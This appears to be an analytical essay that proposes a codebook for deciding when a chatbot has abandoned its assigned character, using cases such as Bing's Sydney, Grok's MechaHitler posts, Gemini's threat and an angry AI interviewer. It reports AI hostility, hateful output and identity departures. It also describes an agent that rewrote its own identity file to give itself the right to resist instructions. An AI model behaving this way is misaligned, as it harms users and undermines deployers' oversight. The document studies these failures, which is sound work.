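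Fraile Navarro ran 40 sessions to reproduce this, and 37 showed some form of the failure, compared with none of 20 sessions in which the description was always present. A single heartbeat was enough to trigger it. But when a conversation rich in Paul's personality came just before the description disappeared, the agent didn't treat Paul as a stranger in any of 20 sessions. Putting the description back restored Paul every time Fraile Navarro tried it, including in five sessions where the agent had already begun to treat Paul as somebody else.

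The apparent recoveries were mostly false. Contradicting the agent, as the original user had done, restored normal conversation in 13 of the 37 affected sessions. In this test and a larger repeat, Fraile Navarro then asked agents that had recovered this way a neutral question, "Who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose description had stayed in place. In another test, the greeting didn't use Paul's name, and all ten agents replied without visible confusion but said they were Claude when asked directly.

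"I'm Claude" is a departure from character here because the person who set up the agent had made it Paul. The statement is true of the underlying model and would be the correct answer in Anthropic's own chatbot, and the judge in the steering experiment would have labelled it "assistant". Coders therefore have to judge whether a claim contradicts the assigned character, regardless of whether the claim is true. If a company gives its chatbot a human name and a home town, the chatbot stays in character when it mentions them, though there may be other reasons to object.

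*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) similarly separates persona or role continuity from stable style and opinions. Persona or role continuity means keeping a declared identity and role over time and enforcing the limits that come with them. The separation is useful in Paul's case because the agent could sound normal after it had stopped speaking as Paul.

This distinction is also easy to get wrong in a codebook. Three language models used Fraile Navarro's original categories to code the same 17 answers from properly instructed agents, and their counts of answers that identified as Paul ranged from 6 to 17. The agents kept mentioning both names, typically as Paul with Opus 4.5 "under the hood". A stricter version accepted only answers that left out the underlying model, and no agent in either group passed. In the final version, the coders judged which identity the word "I" referred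 to, and all three coded the answers identically. Fraile Navarro devised this version after seeing the disagreement, and the study covers one model in one software set-up, so the perfect agreement may not carry over. The question is still a good one for incident coding, because a chatbot can name the technology it runs on and still speak as the product.

These agents gave no sign of the change until someone asked. A lack of identity claims in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that the assigned character is still in place.

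### Where a name comes from

An alternate name can appear in a conversation for several reasons, some of which have little to do with the chatbot's character. It therefore may not be a firmer marker than other claims about identity, even though it is a single word that a coder can search for.

The deployer may have chosen the new name. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up on the shop, states that the company named its shopkeeper Claudius. An outsider might think a Claude model that signs itself "Claudius" had renamed itself, when it was using the name its deployer had given it. The same is true of Paul, though in that case the suspicious name was Claude.

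The name Sydney also came from the developers, as a code name that leaked. If the chatbot had only admitted to the name when asked, it would have broken its rule against disclosing it but remained Bing. In the 44th reply, it instead used the name to deny being Bing.

Sometimes the model makes up a name for itself, as steered Qwen did with Alex Carter. An invented name is better evidence of a changed character than one that someone supplied, provided that nobody had asked for a fictional person. The names Alice Smith and Bob Jones aren't evidence of a changed character, because Bing Chat used them for its supposed makers rather than itself.

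Users and headline writers can also give a chatbot a name. In the spring of 2025, some users of X called Grok "Woke Grok" because it contradicted right-wing talking points, according to *MechaHitler (Grok)*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes. Such a name shows what people thought of the chatbot, and a coder should ignore it unless the chatbot adopted it.

### Who first said "MechaHitler"?

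Grok's most notorious name, MechaHitler, is harder to classify. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. By 8 July it was posting antisemitic remarks on X, recommending Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and calling itself MechaHitler. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces the name to a character in the video game Wolfenstein and reports that Grok later described its use as "pure satire". The Intercept (2025) wrote that Grok "gave itself a new name". A coder who read only the Intercept article would probably record that the model invented the name.

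The posts suggest that Grok picked up the name "MechaHitler" from a user. On 8 July, a user joked about Musk "coming out of a K-hole to find he made MechaHitler", and Grok used the name for itself in a number of replies. According to Know Your Meme, which reproduces the post, most of Grok's MechaHitler posts were responses to it.

In a second account, too, users supplied the name. The blogger thezvi collected posts in *No, Grok, No* as the episode unfolded. The discussion implies that someone asked Grok to choose between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew", and that Grok chose the former and praised it as efficient and unyielding. One person quoted in the post had searched for ten minutes and found nothing that amounted to Grok "proclaiming itself" MechaHitler. The blogger considers that phrase a stretch, "but only a bit", because the trick was feeble and Grok could have given the other answer.

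A user probably introduced the name MechaHitler, but this isn't proven. Know Your Meme marks its entry as still under evaluation. The user's joke also seems to respond to something Grok had already written, which could have been its praise of Hitler or, conceivably, an earlier post containing the name. Many of Grok's posts are gone, and thezvi warns that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so even a genuine screenshot may not show what prompted the reply. In one widely shared screenshot, Grok opens with "Yo, MechaHitler here", but without the message it was answering, nobody can tell whether Grok brought up the name there or repeated it.

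xAI's own explanation fits a borrowed name. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from the Grok account, according to which the company ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. One told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response". Another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. As a result, the statement says, Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a related statement that blames outdated code for making Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts".

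The company has an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of instructions, and thezvi doubts that such a small change could have done so much alone. But thezvi notes that, by all reports, the public Grok account misbehaved and the private version of the chatbot did not. This at least points to something in the public set-up, such as its instructions or the threads it was reading.

The explanation makes the replies hard to code. If the deployer told Grok to match the tone of the thread, Grok was partly following instructions when it took up a user's joke. But the assigned character covers identity and limits as well as manner. xAI still presented the product as Grok and complained that the chatbot had ignored its "core values", so by that standard the replies broke Grok's limits. It is less certain that a second character was speaking, because a chatbot that mirrors everyone may have no settled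 character to replace.

Users may supply a chatbot's new name without prompting the rest of its behavior. According to The Decoder, observers noticed antisemitic comments in threads with no clear prompting. A coder should therefore record the source of the name separately from the source of the hostility.

The name came back a week later by another route. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, the next version, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler. The answer in the second incident therefore came from publicity about the first, though a coder who saw the same name in both sets of July reports might think a character had survived the change of model.

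### Which names and claims should count

The table turns these cases into a coding scheme for the alternate-name marker. It is a proposal, and nobody has tried it out.

| Origin of the name | Example | Should it count? | What the coder has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the deployer for the product | Claudius, Paul | No, this is the assigned name | The name in the deployer's documentation |
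| Code name, or name of the underlying model | Sydney; Claude in place of Paul | Yes, if the chatbot uses it instead of the assigned name | Which name the word "I" refers to |
| Supplied by a user or a web search | MechaHitler, probably | Only if the chatbot later uses it unprompted | The earlier messages and any search results |
| Invented by the model | Alex Carter | Yes, unless someone asked for a fictional person | The user's requests and the hidden instructions |
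| Coined by the press or the public | Woke Grok | No | Whether the chatbot ever applied it to itself |

"Unprompted" means the chatbot uses the name in reply to a message that neither contains nor asks for it. The reasoning behind this condition is the same as for invited turns in the persistence rule.

An identity claim should count as a marker of character failure if the chatbot, speaking as "I", contradicts its assigned character and the user did not supply or request the content of the claim. An answer to a neutral question such as "who am I talking to?" can count, but an answer to an invitation to describe a hidden self does not. Requested role-play and figures of speech like "I get your frustration" don't count either. If the chatbot names the wrong maker, that should be recorded as a factual error unless it also goes on to speak as the other maker's product.

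By this test, Claudius's claim about wearing a blazer counts, as does "I'm Claude" from an agent that was supposed to be Paul. Bing Chat's claim to be Sydney counts under both markers, and this overlap will matter when the markers are added up. Gemini's "you, human" does not count because it implies only that the speaker isn't human, which is true of Gemini and consistent with its assigned character.

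The surviving record does not show whether Grok or a user introduced the name "MechaHitler", so the alternate name is coded "not determinable". One complete thread could change that if it showed Grok introducing the name to someone who had not mentioned it. Coders will often have to use the same code for less famous names, because most press reports quote the chatbot's line and leave out the message before it.

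## When does hostility towards the user amount to an attitude?

A chatbot can turn on its user while keeping its assigned name and making no claims about what it is. People call this hostility, but they use the word for at least three kinds of output:

- An insult passes judgement on a person. Gemini called Reddy a stain on the universe.
- A hateful statement about a group attacks people who may have no part in the conversation, as Grok's antisemitic posts did.
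- A sustained grievance is a complaint about something the user did, and the chatbot keeps returning to it. Bing Chat's quarrel with testers over what year it was is an example.

Only the grievance resembles an attitude in the everyday sense, a settled view of someone that affects how one treats them, but it isn't necessarily the most harmful of the three. Gemini's single message was far worse than a quarrel about the date, so severity is a poor guide to whether a chatbot has changed character.

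### Four things to check

"Attitude" is too vague a word for a codebook, but a coder can check four parts of it separately:

- Target: the reply attacks, threatens or demeans the person in the conversation.
- Grievance: the reply complains about something the user did, and any later complaints fit with it.
- Reference back: the reply mentions something that happened before the user's latest message.
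- No request: the user did not ask for abuse, or for a scene that calls for it.

This division is a new proposal, but it borrows some features from the scheme that *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026) used to code both human quarrels and a chatbot's versions of them.

Tantucci and Culpeper identified the target by checking whether a speaker used "you" to mean the person addressed, not "anyone". This test is easy to apply, but it misses attacks that avoid the word and counts insults that a chatbot writes for one fictional character to say to another. A statement about a group should count only if the chatbot applies it to the user, for example after the user mentions belonging to that group.

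A grievance can be unfounded. Bing Chat had no grounds for complaint, because the testers were right about the year, but it was still complaining about something they had done. Gemini's message to Reddy passed one judgement after another without naming anything he had done, so it had a consistent tone but did not express a grievance.

A coder should count a reply as referring back only if it mentions an earlier event, because nearly every reply responds to the latest message in some way. Repeated wording is also weak evidence. Tantucci and Culpeper measured how much speakers reused each other's language, which is a sign of engagement in human conversation. But language models readily copy from their input, as Huang and colleagues found with computer code.

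The last test is whether the user requested hostility or only provoked it. A user who swears at a chatbot has not asked to be sworn at, and most deployers presumably want the chatbot to stay civil anyway. It seems best to record provocation in a separate field, because it makes a hostile reply less surprising but does not make hostility part of the assigned character.

A reply can meet any of these tests without swear words. Tantucci and Culpeper use the term "implicational impoliteness" for remarks that offend only by implication, such as a warm "thank you so very much" to someone who has just damaged the speaker's car. A small earlier study by Culpeper suggested that people may judge such remarks more harshly than open abuse.

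### ChatGPT in a parking dispute

Tantucci and Culpeper wanted to know whether a chatbot trained to be polite would answer rudeness with rudeness. They used five real arguments over parking that someone present had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0, now an old model, everything the people had said so far and the prompt "Give me the most plausible response by Xn to Yn", where X and Y were two of the speakers and n was the turn number. After each reply, they asked the model to explain its choice.

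Some of the results were nasty. In the third dispute, between a driver and a passer-by, the model had the driver call the other man a "speccy little gobshite". It then had the passer-by threaten to key the driver's car.

To measure the pattern, Tantucci and Culpeper gave every turn a score:

impoliteness = 2 × insulting formulae + impolite words + personalisation + scaled word count

An insulting formula is a stock pattern such as "you are a ..." followed by an insult. Personalisation is 1 if the speaker uses "you" for the other person and 0 otherwise. Before the adjustment for length, "idiot" scores 3, because it is both a formula and an impolite word, and "you idiot" scores 4. The score measures how much rude language a turn contains, not how much it would hurt, so a polite request that somebody die could score very low.

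The model was less rude than the people, averaging 1.04 points per turn against their 1.57 (a difference of 0.53, interval 0.08 to 0.97), and it used about a third as many impolite words. But it relied more on sarcasm and other implied insults, which appeared in 27 per cent of its turns and 9 per cent of the human ones. When one driver threatened violence, the real passer-by swore at him, while the model's version of the passer-by mocked him as a "real tough guy".

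The model's rudeness also grew by about 0.08 points per turn as the disputes went on (interval 0.01 to 0.14). Tantucci and Culpeper describe this as one point every 15 turns, and a single extra swear word adds one point on the scale. They also report that the model, like the people, roughly matched the rudeness of the previous turn, but the estimates behind this finding are imprecise and are compatible with an average mismatch of around half a point.

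Lancaster University's announcement of the study, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, goes much further. It states that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", and Tantucci describes the model as "effectively overruling" its moral safeguards. Revenge implies a grudge against someone, and the experiment gives little reason to think the model had one.

The prompt was to write the most plausible thing that a particular person would say in a quarrel. The model wrote both the driver's insult and the threat against the driver, and it could hardly have held both men's grudges, just as a novelist can write both sides of an argument without being angry with either character. The model's explanations also suggest that it was not hostile. In one, it wrote that the passer-by could either escalate or justify himself, and that its suggested line did the latter. A chatbot's account of its own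 reasons is poor evidence of what caused a reply, but the manner of these accounts is relevant because ChatGPT kept writing like an assistant analysing a transcript between the insults. At some points it also asked for confirmation that the material was for academic work and not meant to cause harm.

The escalation also has a simple explanation. Human disputes of this kind tend to get ruder as they go on, and the model's input contained more rudeness at every turn, so a plausible reply to the fifteenth turn would be ruder than one to the first.

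Tantucci and Culpeper would object that they never asked the model to reproduce the human conversations, and that it chose its own response each time. That is reasonable, since nothing in the prompt required an insult and the model often avoided one. It was also sometimes rude where the real speaker had been polite. When a woman joined the third dispute, she said "Excuse me" and asked the passer-by to move, while the model's version of her told him to get a grip. But that looks like a wrong guess about how bystanders behave, and it didn't make the model any ruder to the researchers.

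A better test of attitude would direct the rudeness at the chatbot itself. Tantucci and Culpeper cite an experiment in which Quan and Chen did this by sending ChatGPT 4.0 artificially impolite prompts. The chatbot became less engaged than with polite users, but not clearly impolite. The two experiments used different material, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the insults in the parking disputes depended on asking the chatbot to speak for someone in a quarrel.

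The study shows that a model with safety training will write abuse and threats when a long quarrel leads up to them, and a developer may well want to prevent that. It also shows coders that two of the four tests are weak on their own. The model's lines contain grievances and respond to earlier turns because a competent scene needs both. The lines are not evidence of an attitude towards the user, because the user had asked for them and they were aimed at somebody else.

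### The angry job interviewer

A video that spread in October 2026 shows an AI avatar interviewing a TikTok user called The Dreadful Studio for a management position. He answered in a made-up language. Tangermann's Futurism article *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying* (2026) quotes the avatar's replies. It told him that it had asked about his qualifications, "not for a string of random words". As he carried on, it called the interview "an absolute waste of my time" and asked whether he was having a breakdown or lacked "the capacity to speak English". IBTimes UK's *Man Ragebaits AI Interviewer With Gibberish Answers and Almost Made It 'Cry'* (2026) also describes an interviewer that grew more confrontational as the invented words continued.

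These replies pass all four tests. The avatar addressed the candidate, consistently complained about his answers, and referred back to its own question. The candidate had not asked for abuse, though he had provoked it, as the word "ragebaits" in the headline implies.

Even so, the avatar was probably taking its role as interviewer too far, not changing character. A human interviewer who had lost patience might say any of the quoted lines. The avatar kept to the subject of the interview, and in the quoted lines it never used a new name or claimed to be somebody else. "My time" is a figure of speech, much like "I get your frustration". The remark about a breakdown would breach most employers' limits, but a chatbot can breach its limits without changing character.

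The interviewer's hidden instructions could show how far it departed from its assigned manner. It may have been told to be demanding and to challenge evasive answers, in which case it followed its instructions with terrible judgement. If it was told to be courteous throughout, it failed completely. Either way, the quoted lines would not show that a second character had replaced the interviewer.

Gibberish alone doesn't make an AI interviewer angry. Tech Times UK's *AI Recruiter Falls for 'Chick Bongo' and 'Raccoon Protocols'* (2026) describes how an avatar named Dana Whitfield interviewed the content creator Graham Zip the previous month. He introduced himself as Chick Bongo, claimed six years of "sprucewood" and remarked that "every pharmacist is a hallway". The avatar politely summarised each answer and promised to be in touch about the next steps. The difference may come from the models,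 their instructions or the gibberish itself, since Graham used English words in the rhythm of office talk, which are easier to paraphrase than invented ones.

Tangermann also quotes a viewer who noticed that the angry avatar smiled attentively whenever the candidate spoke and frowned once he stopped. Most likely, the software shows a standard listening face during the candidate's turn, whatever the avatar has just said. A coder should therefore judge hostility by the avatar's words rather than its expression. Such videos also need some caution, because BFM.ru's *ИИ все чаще проводит собеседования для приема на работу* (2026), a Russian report on AI recruitment, describes clips of people trolling AI recruiters as partly staged. The report is describing the genre rather than this clip, but a full recording would be better evidence than selected quotations.

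The table applies the four tests to the main cases.

| Case | Aimed at the user? | Grievances that fit together? | Refers back? | Unrequested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's threat to Reddy | Yes | No | No | Yes, on the available record |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Mostly no, at a group | No | Not determinable | In some threads |
| ChatGPT in the parking disputes | No, at another speaker | Yes | Yes | No |
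| The angry interviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but provoked |
| Bing Chat's quarrel with Roose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though he had asked about a darker side |

Hostility towards the user is present if the first and last answers are yes, as they are for Gemini's threat. It amounts to an attitude only if all four answers are yes, as they are for the interviewer and Bing Chat. The interviewer's case also shows that an attitude can belong to the assigned character.

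### Is the coherence in the text or in the reader?

The tests for grievance and reference back depend on a transcript being coherent in a way that different readers would recognise. Bing Chat prompted an argument about whether this is true.

Some people who followed the early conversations with Bing's chatbot thought that it was hostile in a consistent way. It was defensive and easily wounded, even with users who had approached it differently. Many of them were provoking it, but they had not described the personality that came out. On this view, they had triggered a sensitivity that was already there. The same messages would not have produced anything similar from ChatGPT or Claude at the time, which usually had to be asked to play a villain before acting like one. So the hostile personality must have come mostly from Bing's model, and perhaps partly from its hidden instructions.

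A counterargument is that readers supply much of the coherence themselves. Tantucci and Culpeper note that users often treat a chatbot's output as though a person had produced it, and cite evidence that people interpret ChatGPT's text much as they interpret human messages. Someone who reads a sulky answer after a sharp one will naturally assume that the same speaker is still upset. Selective sharing adds to the effect, because people posted screenshots of the replies most like the Sydney they had heard about and had little reason to post dull ones. Later testers, including Roose, also knew what to look for.

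Part of this disagreement is about two kinds of coherence. Within one conversation, a model tends to continue the mood of the text so far, so a consistent grievance is real but not very surprising. Any model that had got into a quarrel could produce one, as the parking disputes show. Coherence across many users is harder to explain this way, because their conversations shared no text except the deployer's instructions.

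The argument for the model seems stronger for that second kind. In Soligo and colleagues' puzzle experiment, distress built up more readily in some models than in others. Another model scored the replies, so human readers could not have caused that difference. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that Bing's model had its own way of going wrong. The evidence about Bing consists largely of conversations that people picked out for being strange, and we can't separate the model's effect from that of its instructions using transcripts from a single product.

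A simple experiment could measure how much of a grievance's apparent coherence comes from the reader. Researchers could take hostile replies from several conversations, splice some of them into false transcripts and ask readers which transcripts were genuine. If readers found the spliced grievances as convincing as the real ones, they would be supplying most of the coherence. If they could identify the real ones more often than chance, at least some of the coherence would be in the text.

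Until someone has done this, a coder can guard against the problem by writing down what the chatbot complained about and in which turn it happened. The coder should not record a grievance based on an impression such as "It seems to resent him". A second coder can check a note such as "It objects in reply 12 to the question he asked in message 9". Coders will still need some judgement, and they also disagree about what counts as abusive.

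### Characters that are not hostile

A rule that required hostility would miss some of the clearest recorded departures from character. Bing Chat denied being Bing and declared its love for Roose after their quarrel had ended. Other departures that were not attacks on the user include Claudius's promise to deliver orders in a blazer, the confused reply from the agent that stopped being Paul, and the mystical prose of Lu and colleagues' steered models.

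Self-abasement does not count as hostility towards the user either. When Gemini repeatedly wrote "I am a disgrace" in 2025, it described itself, so the episode fails the first test however long it continued. It is uncertain whether the episode was a character failure, and the lack of hostility towards the user does not help to decide that.

Hostility describes the content of a reply, while a character failure is a departure from the character the deployer assigned. Most products are assigned a friendly character, so hostility usually departs from its manner. But a company could sell a chatbot that insults its customers for fun, or a game could include a villain who threatens the player. The villain would depart from its character if it suddenly apologised and offered to help with a spreadsheet.

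Requiring hostility would also bias a collection of incidents towards conversations that users disliked. Users have an obvious reason to complain when a chatbot threatens them, but if it says it adores them, they may keep talking to it for months and regard the new character as the real one.

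## How could the markers be combined into one rule?

No single marker settles whether a chatbot has changed character, so a codebook needs a rule for combining them. Such a rule is hard to write because the two categories are not opposites. A harmful output is classed as isolated based on whether the behaviour lasted, while a character failure is identified by whether the chatbot spoke as someone else.

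Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It could go wrong in any of these ways:

| | The behaviour did not last | The behaviour lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot spoke as itself | It gives a wrong dosage once, and its other answers are sound | It repeats the same wrong dosage for ten turns |
| The chatbot spoke as someone else | In one reply it is Alex, a nurse of twenty years, who recommends a double dose; the next reply is normal | It becomes Alex and stays Alex for the rest of the conversation |

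The single wrong dosage is an isolated harmful output, and the nurse persona that persists across turns is a character failure. The wrong dosage repeated for ten turns is neither, though it could easily be the most dangerous of the four cases, because a careful user who asks again gets the same answer. The nurse persona that appears only once fits both definitions, because a character failure can last any number of turns.

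Among the real incidents, Bing Chat as Sydney and the Claudius blazer episode belong with the lasting nurse example, and the angry job interviewer belongs with the repeated dosage example. Gemini's threat to Reddy belongs in the upper row, but the shared copy of the conversation doesn't show which column it belongs in.

The persistence marker doesn't quite match the columns of this table because it excludes repeated factual claims. A coder would mark it absent for the ten wrong dosages, which is right for detecting a second character but would hide a serious harm. A codebook should therefore also record how many chatbot turns any kind of harmful behaviour lasted.

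### All of the features, or some of them

A definition can require every feature on a list, as the definition of a square requires four equal sides and four right angles. This is called a monothetic definition. A polythetic definition instead requires a certain number of the listed features without specifying which.

Psychiatry has used polythetic definitions for decades. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history written partly by people involved in the events, reports that in early studies, beginning in 1949, two psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis hardly more often than chance. In response, a group at Washington University in St. Louis published explicit criteria for 14 disorders in 1972. These criteria strongly influenced the 1980 edition of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual.

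Samuel Guze, a member of the group, later explained that such criteria shouldn't require every symptom because few psychiatric disorders have one defining feature. Patients with the same disorder tend to share many symptoms, but there may be no symptom that all of them have. Character failures may be similar. Bing Chat and Claudius both made identity claims, but Claudius kept its assigned name and didn't attack any customers.

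*Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* credits explicit diagnostic definitions and decision rules with dramatically improving reliability, or agreement between psychiatrists, at least in research settings where they used structured interviews. It adds that this success shifted attention to validity, meaning whether the diagnoses correspond to real disorders. Two coders could likewise agree that a chatbot incident shows two of the four markers and both be wrong about what happened.

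The early cutoffs for diagnosing depression had a weak basis. A 1957 list required a change of mood and six of ten other symptoms. When a researcher later asked its author, Cassidy, why he had chosen six, he replied, "It sounded about right." The St. Louis group required five of eight symptoms for a definite diagnosis and apparently never tested that cutoff either. Any threshold for chatbot markers would also start out untested.

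Polythetic definitions also let very different cases share a label. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity*, give the number of combinations that satisfy a rule requiring at least K features out of N:

S(N, K) = Σ N! / (k! (N − k)!), summed from k = K to k = N

Each term counts the ways of having exactly k features. For borderline personality disorder, which requires five of nine, the terms add up to 256 combinations. Depression also requires five of nine, but one must be low mood or loss of interest, which removes 29 combinations and leaves 227. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* cites a survey of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients that found 170 of the 227 combinations.

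If a rule requires at least K of N features, any two cases that satisfy it must share at least 2K − N features, or none if that number is zero or less. Under a five-of-nine rule, the minimum is one, and even that feature may take different forms in the two cases. Fried and Nesse (2015) point out in *Depression sum-scores don't add up* that a single item covers both sleeping too little and sleeping too much, so two patients diagnosed with depression may have no symptom in common.

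A rule that requires at least two of the four markers can be met by 11 combinations (6 + 4 + 1), and two incidents can qualify without sharing a marker. For example, the angry interviewer showed hostility and persistence, while an agent that is supposed to be Paul but once introduces itself as Claude shows an identity claim and an alternate name. A database using this rule would file them together. Requiring three markers would ensure that any two qualifying incidents share at least two, but it would exclude both of these incidents and Claudius.

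### Four rules and six cases

Here are four rules that a codebook might adopt:

- All four: every marker is present.
- Any two: at least two markers are present, in any combination.
- Persistence plus one other: the stance lasts, and at least one of the remaining markers is present.
- Departure: the chatbot speaks as someone other than its assigned character, and the coder records separately how long this lasts.

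The departure rule needs a restriction, because an assigned character includes a manner and limits as well as an identity. Almost any harmful output breaks a limit, so if breaking a limit were enough, nearly every incident would be a character failure. A coder should therefore look for evidence of a different speaker. This will usually be an identity claim or alternate name that meets the conditions for those markers, but other evidence can count. In Deng and colleagues' study, for example, a chatbot said it would go and apologise to the user's manager itself.

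The table applies the rules to five real cases and an invented control. In the control, a shop's chatbot writes a jacket description containing an ethnic slur. The slur isn't directed at the user, and the chatbot's other replies are normal.

When a marker is not determinable, the coder can work out the verdict twice, once assuming the marker is present and once assuming it is absent. If both verdicts are the same, that verdict stands. Otherwise, the verdict is also not determinable. The St. Louis psychiatrist Eli Robins had a similar category, "undiagnosed", for cases with inadequate records.

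| Case | Markers | All four | Any two | Persistence plus one other | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat with Roose | All four | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, lasting |
| Gemini's threat, 2024 | Hostility; persistence not determinable | No | Not determinable | Not determinable | No |
| Grok as MechaHitler | Mostly no hostility towards the user; the rest not determinable | Probably no | Not determinable | Not determinable | Not determinable |
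| Claudius | Identity claim; probably persistence | No | Probably yes | Probably yes | Yes, probably lasting |
| The angry interviewer | Hostility; probably persistence | No | Probably yes | Probably yes | No |
| Slur in a product description | None | No | No | No | No |

Persistence is only probable for Claudius because Anthropic's account summarises the episode instead of giving every message. Creative Good's October 2026 newsletter, *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, quotes three more outbursts from the interviewer: "Stop this immediately", "This is pathetic" and "I am done". Together with the lines Tangermann quoted, these outbursts very likely span three turns, though neither article numbers the turns. Grok's posts were replies to many people in many threads, and the surviving posts don't show whether any single thread contained three turns of the same stance.

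A rule that requires all four markers excludes Claudius. Only Bing Chat satisfies it, and it does so partly by luck, because it quarreled with Roose before it called itself Sydney.

The argument for making persistence compulsory is respectable, but the requirement would exclude the nurse who appears once and any character that drove the user away immediately. The St. Louis criteria for schizophrenia required at least six months of symptoms, because Robins thought the course of the illness mattered much more than the content of a patient's delusions. A coder could similarly argue that how long a chatbot keeps up a stance is more informative than what it says. But a psychiatrist can follow a patient for years, whereas a chatbot conversation ends when the user stops typing.

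The interviewer case shows another weakness in that rule. Only the avatar's hostility persisted, so a coder who counts both hostility and persistence counts the same anger twice. The rule would then treat any chatbot that stays rude for three uninvited turns as a character failure. The departure rule seems to give the right answer, that this was not a character failure, because the avatar kept speaking as an interviewer throughout.

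Creative Good instead contrasts the interviewer with an earlier interview bot that echoed a candidate's nonsense back to him, and concludes that companies are now programming machines to show contempt for people. The newsletter cites no instructions or other documents from the developer, and a chatbot can become hostile without being told to. Bing Chat did so even though Microsoft's instructions told it to be positive. If the newsletter were right, the interviewer's behaviour would still not count as a departure, but the repair would have to start with whoever wrote the instructions.

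One weakness of the departure rule is that an assigned character can change. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent on the OpenClaw platform that could edit the file containing its identity, rules and personality. The file changed 14 times over 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. A coder who compared the agent's behaviour with the latest file might find no departure. It is better to compare the behaviour with the last version that a person wrote or approved, because the assigned character is the one that a developer or deployer has set.

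Coders may also disagree about who is speaking, as happened with Fraile Navarro's three language models, so the departure rule would need an instruction to judge whom the word "I" refers to.

### One sentence, several markers

"Any two" and "persistence plus one other" give the same verdicts on all six cases, so these cases can't help anyone choose between the two rules. A more useful test is an invented case in which a chatbot that has been behaving normally writes, "I am Viktor, and I despise you", and then goes back to normal.

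That sentence contains three markers (an alternate name, an identity claim and hostility towards the user), so it is a character failure under the any-two rule, even though it is a single harmful reply with normal behaviour on either side. It doesn't qualify under "persistence plus one other". Under the departure rule, the coder records a departure that lasted one turn, which is accurate and doesn't suggest that the conversation resembled Roose's. Even without the name, "I despise you" might pass the any-two rule, because it is both an attack and a claim to have feelings.

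Two markers should be stronger evidence than one, but only if the second adds something new. The invented figures used earlier for identity claims show how much this matters. They put the odds of a changed character at 1 to 999, and finding the marker multiplies those odds by 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. If a second marker were equally informative and independent of the first, it would multiply them by 25 again:

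one marker: 1/999 × 25 ≈ 0.025, a probability of about 2.4 per cent

two independent markers: 1/999 × 25 × 25 ≈ 0.63, a probability of about 38 per cent

If the second marker only records the same statement as the first, the probability stays at 2.4 per cent. A coder who treats the two markers as independent would overestimate it sixteenfold.

The worst overlap is between names and identity claims, because a chatbot that says "I am Viktor" has nearly always made a claim about what it is. Write P for persistence, I for an identity claim, N for an alternate name and H for hostility. If N always brings I with it, then

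any two = N, or (P and I), or (P and H), or (I and H)

so an alternate name is enough by itself. Under "persistence plus one other", the same overlap makes the name irrelevant, because every incident with a name already has an identity claim to serve as the other marker. A coder could spend an hour tracing where a name came from without any chance of changing the verdict.

Psychiatric symptom lists have similar redundancies. *Mental Illness Diagnostic Criteria Can Be Simplified With Higher Symptom Prevalence* used simulated patients to test which symptoms affect a diagnosis. In some simulations, low mood and loss of interest were enough to identify every depressive episode correctly, and some of the other symptoms added nothing to the diagnosis.

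The 1957 list counted poor appetite and weight loss separately, but the St. Louis group merged them because, as one member recalled, they were "two sides of the same coin". A codebook could likewise record names and identity claims in separate fields but count them as one marker. This alone wouldn't fix the any-two rule, because Viktor's sentence would still contain two of the remaining three markers, an identity claim and hostility.

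The rule would also have to require the two markers to appear in different replies. That would exclude Viktor's single sentence, but the two markers still wouldn't be fully independent evidence, because one message written as Viktor makes another more likely.

Some evidence should carry no weight. The group dropped constipation from the depression list because, although depressed patients often had it, most constipated people are not depressed. Likewise, a bare "I feel" in a chatbot's reply should not count, because most replies that contain it are not character failures.

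### Matching the rule to the purpose

For counting incidents, the departure rule seems the best of the four. Under it, two of the six cases are character failures, or three if a complete thread showed that Grok had changed character. Either rule that counts the interviewer case as a character failure gives three to five. The all-four rule gives exactly one, because a single missing marker rules a case out. That makes it easy to apply to reports with little detail, but it would leave out most of the incidents that people care about.

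A count that requires persistence would also depend on how long a product lets conversations run. If a deployer allowed only two exchanges per session, no stance could appear in three chatbot turns, so the count of character failures under "persistence plus one other" would drop to zero even if the model behaved as before. Under the departure rule, the count would fall only if fewer conversations contained a departure.

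A researcher looking for cases to study would do better to start by requiring any two markers, or even any one, because they can read the transcripts and discard false alarms but will never see the cases the search missed. Requiring all four would suit someone who wanted a few unmistakable examples to show new coders.

None of the rules is enough to choose a repair. In *M-CARE*, a proposed format for case reports on misbehaving models, Jeong (2026) argues for classifying failures by cause instead of symptom, since the repair depends on the cause. This is the right aim, but an outsider can seldom establish the cause, so a coder who had to name one for every incident would often be guessing. Jeong reports that only one of the format's 20 cases rests on a controlled experiment, and calls the classification a working hypothesis.

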